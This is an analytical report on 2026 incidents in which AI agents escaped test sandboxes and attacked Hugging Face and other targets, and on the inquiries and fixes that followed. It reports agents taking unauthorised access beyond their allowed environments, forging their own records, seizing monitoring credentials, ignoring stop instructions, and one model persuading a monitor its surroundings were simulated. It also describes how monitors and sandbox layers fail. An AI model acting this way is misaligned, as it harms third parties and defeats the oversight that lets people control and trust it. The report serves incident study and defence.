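METR and a Redwood researcher carried out the most detailed outside inquiry into any of the 2026 incidents, at OpenAI. No law required OpenAI to allow it. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was whether ExploitGym had contributed to the bad behaviour.

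OpenAI set the period under investigation at 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warnings in May and the takeover of its own cluster on 19 July. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

The investigators first planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from 29 to 31 July. They worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they raised problems with the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. It eventually gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for the agents' main message board, many of which overlapped with the first set.

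METR checked for itself whether this larger set from OpenAI was complete. Its researchers picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the set for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A check like this helps investigators notice what is missing when their evidence comes from the company under investigation, but it could not reveal evidence from outside the agreed dates.

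METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run OpenAI's models, which did most of the reading. Credits that an investigator spends on the investigation are less of a conflict of interest than a fee. But the inquiry also depended on OpenAI because the company controlled how much text METR could process per minute, a limit it raised from 40 million tokens to 400 million over the three visits.

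OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and its reason was usually to protect intellectual property. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details about how the main model was trained and used. In return, METR could state whether it thought OpenAI had withheld anything important. METR wrote that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

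### Was the inquiry independent?

Critics mainly object to the questions METR did not ask. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers "did a good job" but said almost nothing about OpenAI's organisational failures. They did not examine what OpenAI knew and when. A company can keep the most embarrassing facts out of even a completely honest inquiry if it chooses the inquiry's dates and excludes its own conduct.

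In a footnote about its independence, METR says that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies. It knew that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and it says this influenced its judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR also made some of the changes to emphasis and tone that OpenAI suggested. The investigators nevertheless stand by their substantive conclusions and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

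The footnote is unusually candid, but it also supports the critics. An investigator who needs the company's permission for the next inquiry has a reason to be gentle in this one, even if nobody asks for favours. METR still seems to have reached its own conclusions on the questions it covered. It disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and it reported in detail on agents forging their own records. The inquiry is therefore good evidence about what the agents did, but it provides almost no evidence about how well OpenAI managed them, so it would be a mistake to cite it as an independent review of the company.

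Forlini also points out that OpenAI's own report did not include the exact prompt the company gave the agents. METR had access to the agents' instructions and summarised the main ones, but outsiders still can't check the full wording.

### Anthropic's agreement and METR's wider proposal

Anthropic's later agreement with METR looks considerably better. The investigation covers all four incidents and initially runs for eight weeks, compared with six days on site at OpenAI. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Both organisations must agree to any extension, so Anthropic could refuse one, though it says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

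It is unclear whether METR has finished. Anthropic announced the agreement in early September, and eight weeks of work starting then would have ended in early November, but the work may have started later or lasted longer. Until METR's findings are available, Anthropic's terms are better evidence of its willingness to be examined than of what an examination would find.

METR wants developers to log every incident in which an agent clearly violates their intentions and to routinely investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them closely. By May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents at several companies, including sandbox escapes and fabricated results.

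The investigators would first establish what the agents did and whether they might have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the model's training, for example by checking how often similar behaviour had appeared or by training a version without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. They would also assess whether the developer's planned fixes were likely to address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with a narrower one first to give the public the basic facts.

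By this standard, METR's work at OpenAI was only the narrow first stage. The investigators had transcripts and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but they did not investigate the model's training. They also could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible response to a model that had just attacked another company, but it prevents outsiders from testing what would make the model do it again. OpenAI could let investigators run the model later on a machine with no network connection.

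### What an air-accident investigator can do

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate without the airline's permission. It can issue subpoenas, inspect the wreckage and take the flight recorders. Federal rules require the operator to preserve the wreckage and relevant records until the board takes custody of them. The board decides which questions to ask, publishes its findings and recommends changes. The US Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to any recommendations it receives.

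The NTSB also investigates accidents without assigning blame or liability. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents. US law bars anyone from using the board's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although the underlying facts can still be presented in court. Pilots and engineers therefore have less reason to hide their mistakes from the board.

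No organisation in the United States has this combination of powers over AI incidents. METR is not trying to punish anyone, but it can't compel a company to answer. California's attorney general can demand documents, but he is suing OpenAI, so the company's lawyers have good reason to disclose as little as the law allows. In the EU, the AI Office can demand information from developers and have independent experts evaluate their models, but it also enforces the rules.

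In 2022 the United States set up a similar body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled partly on the NTSB and with members from government and industry. In 2024 the board concluded that a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service had been preventable and criticised the company's security culture. The board could not issue subpoenas, so it depended on companies to cooperate. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating another Chinese hacking campaign. A board for AI incidents would need powers and independence set out in law, so that neither a company nor an administration could easily end an inquiry.

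Even a strong board would find AI incidents harder to investigate than plane crashes. An airliner crash is noticed immediately, but some of the 2026 intrusions went unnoticed for months. An agent may also be able to alter the records of its own actions. Investigators also depend on the company having kept records in the first place. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in January 2024, the NTSB asked Boeing for its records of work on that panel, and Boeing said it could find none. Developers would need to keep complete logs where the agents could not access them.

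An AI board would face some problems that aviation has already dealt with. Accident investigators rely on manufacturers for technical expertise, so the NTSB lets manufacturers take part while it keeps control of the inquiry and its conclusions. When an accident involves several countries, the one where it happened usually leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was designed, built or registered can participate. A similar rule could have helped with the AISI incident, in which a British institute tested American models and an agent attacked a project that a student in Texas was watching. An AI board could not investigate every sandbox escape in depth, so it would still need short reports from developers to find the few escapes that deserved a full inquiry.

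## Which fixes would prevent a repeat, and how well are they tested?

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped much of their riskiest testing and training after the July incidents, then restarted it in stages as they repaired their systems. Most of the repairs address a specific failure from the summer. Almost all the evidence that the repairs work comes from the two companies, which tested several of them on records of incidents they already knew about.

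### What the companies paused

OpenAI began on 20 July by blocking ExploitGym, cutting its research containers off from the package service and all other outbound connections, and requiring every workload there to run in a small virtual machine. It later removed the package service from that environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack, and of models derived from it.

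OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a wider slowdown. The company suspended research runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools, then decided case by case which workloads could resume. It also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In mid-August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many workloads had not restarted because engineers had not yet moved them to more secure environments.

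Part of this slowdown had another cause. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model with such capabilities can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

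Anthropic paused outside organisations' cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed. Anthropic was keeping some environments closed until staff could review them by hand or deploy a better monitor.

These restarts were more cautious than OpenAI's restart in early July, when the company had mainly fixed the flaw it knew about. The newer measures assume that agents will keep finding unknown flaws.

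OpenAI lists its repairs under the heading "Changes made", but some were still in development when it published the list. Their status at the end of August was roughly as follows.

| Failure | Remedy | In place | Under way or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open connection in a contractor's environment | No internet access by default, with a check before each evaluation | Anthropic follows this rule and has asked its partners to commit to it | Similar rules for partners who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards |
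| Route out through a shared service | Remove or harden the service | OpenAI removed the package service from its research containers | OpenAI was still moving paused workloads to new environments |
| Escape from a container | Virtual machines | OpenAI requires them for high-risk code; Anthropic moved its high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation | Continuous attacks by the companies' own models to find weaknesses |
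| Nobody watching the run | Live monitoring | Both companies monitor cyber evaluations | OpenAI aims to cover every workload that uses tools |
| Slow decision to stop | A rule that staff pause first | OpenAI expects a pause within 30 minutes of a severe alert, unless staff can show it is false | Automatic shutdown if nobody responds; a tool to stop runs across the company |

### Checking that a sealed test is sealed

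Anthropic's new rules for partners address the failure in Irregular's tests. A cyber evaluation should have no internet access by default, and its only outside connection should be to the model. The credentials for that connection stay outside the sandbox, and the evaluator must verify the whole setup before every evaluation.

An evaluator can check for an open connection in seconds by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox, but this would not reveal an indirect route like the one through OpenAI's package service. Anthropic therefore also wants partners to have the model under test examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise closely, and the sandbox should ideally sit inside a second one. The second sandbox is sensible because Anthropic's models have not reliably stopped when they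 should.

A short trial can easily miss a way out that an agent rarely finds. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a certain flaw in any run. Fifty trial runs would miss it about 95% of the time, but an evaluation with 10,000 runs would almost certainly find it. Anthropic recommends long trials for this reason.

Repeating the check before each evaluation also matters. OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open an unintended gap. Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox software, but it found several misconfigurations that models had used. None led to a break-in elsewhere, and the company was still fixing them at the end of August.

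AISI no longer gives its agents internet access by default, which removes the main condition for its July incident. When a test needs access, Anthropic says it will work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its scope.

### Shared services, credentials and virtual machines

OpenAI's agents got around its network controls through the package service, so a ban on internet access must cover any service that can connect on an agent's behalf as well as direct connections. OpenAI now bars high-risk workloads from both direct and indirect internet access, and enforces this with separate controls around the sandbox and the cluster. Other controls are meant to stop a workload from changing its own network boundary, as agents did on 19 July when they created gateways to the internet.

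High-risk workloads can still use a cache of internet content when a specific task needs it. Agents misused OpenAI's earlier web cache in May, so this cache needs as much testing as the service OpenAI removed.

Giving each run its own credentials would make agents easier to trace and cut off, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from communicating, because the second message board did not depend on the shared credential. Each run also needs its own storage, or a package service that hides other runs' requests from it.

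Anthropic had begun similar repairs in April, months before it knew of any intrusion. It blocked outbound traffic by default on its computing clusters, retired some shared services and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems. But Anthropic concedes that this work missed evaluations, especially third-party ones, even though evaluations are where the company tells its models to attack things.

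Virtual machines guard against the kind of kernel exploit that let OpenAI's agents out of a container on 19 July. An agent that exploits the kernel of its own virtual machine controls only that machine, unless it can also break the software that runs the virtual machine. A virtual machine would have made no difference in Irregular's or AISI's tests, where the agents left through a connection that was already open.

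### Three layers that fail together

OpenAI says each security goal needs several overlapping controls that are independent of one another. Independence is the hardest of these conditions to meet, and a simple calculation shows how much it matters.

Suppose a test has three layers of protection: a sandbox, a network control and a monitor that can stop the run. Each fails once in 100 runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same run is

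0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million.

Now suppose all three layers rely on one service, such as a server that issues credentials, and that an agent who controls this server can switch off every layer. If agents take over the server in a fraction *s* of runs, the chance that all three layers fail is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.000001.

If *s* is one in 100, the result is almost exactly one in 100, so the evaluator is hardly safer with three layers than with one.

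| Protection | Chance of complete failure in a run | Expected failures in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| Three independent layers | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 |
| Three layers that share a service, which fails in 1 run in 100 | About 1 in 100 | About 100 |
| Three layers that share a service, which fails in 1 run in 10,000 | About 1 in 9,900 | About 1 |

A fourth layer that also fails once in 100 runs would cut the risk from one in 100 to one in 10,000 if it didn't depend on the same server as the others, but wouldn't reduce the risk at all if it did. An evaluator should therefore look for what its layers have in common before adding another.

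OpenAI's package service was a shared weakness of this kind, because it undermined both the network controls and the separation between runs. Agents also obtained credentials for the security monitoring tool on 19 July, so the monitoring was not fully separate from what it monitored.

The shared weakness can also be a mistaken assumption, as when Anthropic wrongly believed its tests were offline. The calculation also overstates the protection that independent layers provide, because it treats failures as random. A model skilled enough to break one layer is more likely than average to break the next, and an agent that finds a way through may share it with others.

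### Clear limits and a way to give up

Anthropic's partners must now state in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are in scope. Limits should be written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open and makes the claim false.

Researchers have tested written limits more thoroughly than most other remedies. In both Anthropic's and AISI's re-runs, these limits made Mythos 5 attack less often but did not always stop it. Repeating the limits during a long run might help, but evaluators should not rely on them in place of a sealed network.

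Anthropic also wants evaluators to confirm that each task has a solution. This is easy for a puzzle the evaluator designed but much harder for a benchmark built from real software flaws. For example, deleting the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model at OpenAI has solved could also remove the tasks that best show whether a new model has improved.

Companies have trouble finding broken tasks even when they look for them. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month to repair them. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as broken tasks, misconfigurations and rewards for cheating. Anthropic says some flawed environments still got through, in some cases because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A task can also become impossible halfway through, as happened to Anthropic's research model.

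Agents therefore need both solvable tasks and a way to give up, and Anthropic's re-runs suggest that this option works best if agents have it early. The quit command also has to work, which it did not in the January incident. However, some agents will give up on tasks they could have solved, so the evaluator may underestimate the model. Running a sample of tasks with and without the option would measure this effect.

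### Monitors that can stop a run

Anthropic's new classifier checks whether an agent is aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If so, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. In OpenAI's system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more compute. The investigators examine the agent's actions and reasoning and can page staff.

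Anthropic tested its monitors on its own incidents and reports that the live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the first three incidents, and the classifiers that check autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two of those three. But a new offline monitor, which looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness after a run has finished, missed the Mythos 5 case.

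The offline monitor failed because it accepted Mythos 5's repeated claims that its surroundings were simulated, and so judged that nobody could be harmed. A monitor that only checks whether a run has reached the internet doesn't have to assess those claims. This is a good reason to use at least one monitor that doesn't use the model's reasoning, alongside those that do. Anthropic also tells its partners to give the monitor the scope of the exercise, so that it can check the model's actions against something other than the model's own account.

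OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in began early on 11 July, so the page would have come by early on 10 July. That would probably have been soon enough to protect Hugging Face, if staff had acted on it. Agents took over the Modal customer's container on the morning of 9 July, so the page may not have come in time to protect that customer. In a preliminary experiment, OpenAI also found that the system that reviews risky actions in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested.

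These results are encouraging, but both companies tested monitors on attacks they had already studied. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight has improved its searches for this kind of behaviour. A future agent may do something nobody has thought to look for. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found weaknesses in the company's monitoring as of 21 July, before the later changes.

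Monitors also need accurate records. Agents in the July attack tried to falsify their records, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. Keeping those logs out of the agents' reach is one protection that seems to have worked.

Detection rates mean little unless a company also reports how often its monitor flags harmless runs. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 runs, five of which are real intrusions. It catches all five but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, or about 100 runs. Fewer than one alert in 20 is then real, and staff who have investigated dozens of harmless runs may start to dismiss alerts, as Anthropic's reviewers did with flawed training environments.

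Penalising a model in training whenever a monitor catches it may teach the model to avoid being caught. Anthropic says it modified its classifier for training environments so as not to reward such evasion.

### Who can halt a run

OpenAI's staff had an alert on 27 June and let the run continue, so better detection alone would not have prevented what followed. Under the new rule, staff no longer need proof that something is wrong before they pause a run. A severe alert is enough unless they can rule it out.

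The rule may still be too slow for an attack in progress. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detection, and staff then have another 30 minutes to investigate. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board 26 minutes after the first leak of its internal files. An hour is short enough only if the monitor detects the earlier steps, such as an agent reaching the internet.

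Anthropic's classifier avoids the delay by blocking the action first and calling a person afterwards. Whenever the classifier is wrong, it ends a harmless run. That seems acceptable in a hacking test, where a lost run wastes only some computing time, but blocking is harder to justify when an agent is halfway through useful work for a customer.

OpenAI is also working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page. When it published its plan in August, it had not finished its rules on who may stop a run, isolate systems or approve a restart.

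### Rules for contractors

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the rules on isolation, scope, solvable tasks and live monitoring. This is much better than the earlier arrangement, where each company could assume that the other had checked the network. But a commitment doesn't guarantee compliance, and Irregular's customers had believed that its tests were offline.

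A developer could verify more, because evaluators need access to the model to run a test. The developer could withhold that access until it receives the result of a network check for the upcoming evaluation. Both companies would then have a record of who checked what, which was missing from the public accounts of the Irregular incidents.

The new rules also conflict with the old deadlines. Irregular's customers usually wanted results within two or three days, but Anthropic now wants partners to test their sandboxes at length with the model they are about to evaluate, which they can't do before it exists. Unless developers hand over models earlier or wait longer for results, contractors will have a reason to shorten the checks.

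Anthropic's rules do not bind other developers, several of which used the same contractor. A shared minimum standard would therefore protect outsiders better than separate rules for each customer.

### What outsiders think of the evidence

In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence.

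This is weak support for the repairs. If the risk is low because models can't yet do enough damage, it will rise as they improve, even if the safeguards work as well as they do now. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

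Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

A more basic problem, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. A model that does well on alignment tests may simply have learned to do well on those tests. An outside auditor therefore has little to check a company's claim against.

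That problem is much worse for claims about a model's intentions than for claims about its environment. An outsider can test whether a sandbox reaches the internet, whether one run can read another's files, and how long staff take to stop a run. A developer could also invite outsiders to plant a harmless leak in a test without telling the staff on duty. If neither the monitor nor the staff noticed, the developer would learn about the weakness before an agent exploited it.

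### What the fixes cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, though the figure varies widely between workloads. OpenAI also reports that the new security requirements have caused great cost and delays to its research. Anthropic's earlier security effort took about 150 product engineers away from their usual work and temporarily stopped work on most new features.

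These are large sums for anyone else, but some of the most useful fixes cost very little. Testing a connection, writing down the test's scope and checking that the quit command works take minutes or hours. Evaluators with small budgets should start with these, because open connections caused more of the known incidents than sophisticated escapes did.

Stricter isolation also makes tests less realistic, and substitutes for the internet, such as copied web pages and imitation websites, take work to build.

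Research access is harder to protect. During Anthropic's pause, outside organisations could not run cyber evaluations on its unreleased models, even though outside testing is one of the few checks on a company's own claims. OpenAI sensibly moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first, but that did not help researchers elsewhere.

The new requirements could also exclude small evaluators that can't afford hardened sandboxes and constant monitoring. Developers could provide these systems, but an evaluator that works entirely inside a developer's environment is less independent, and the developer can see everything the evaluator does. It would be better for evaluators to use a standard sandbox and monitor that they run on their own machines and that outside security experts have already tried to break.
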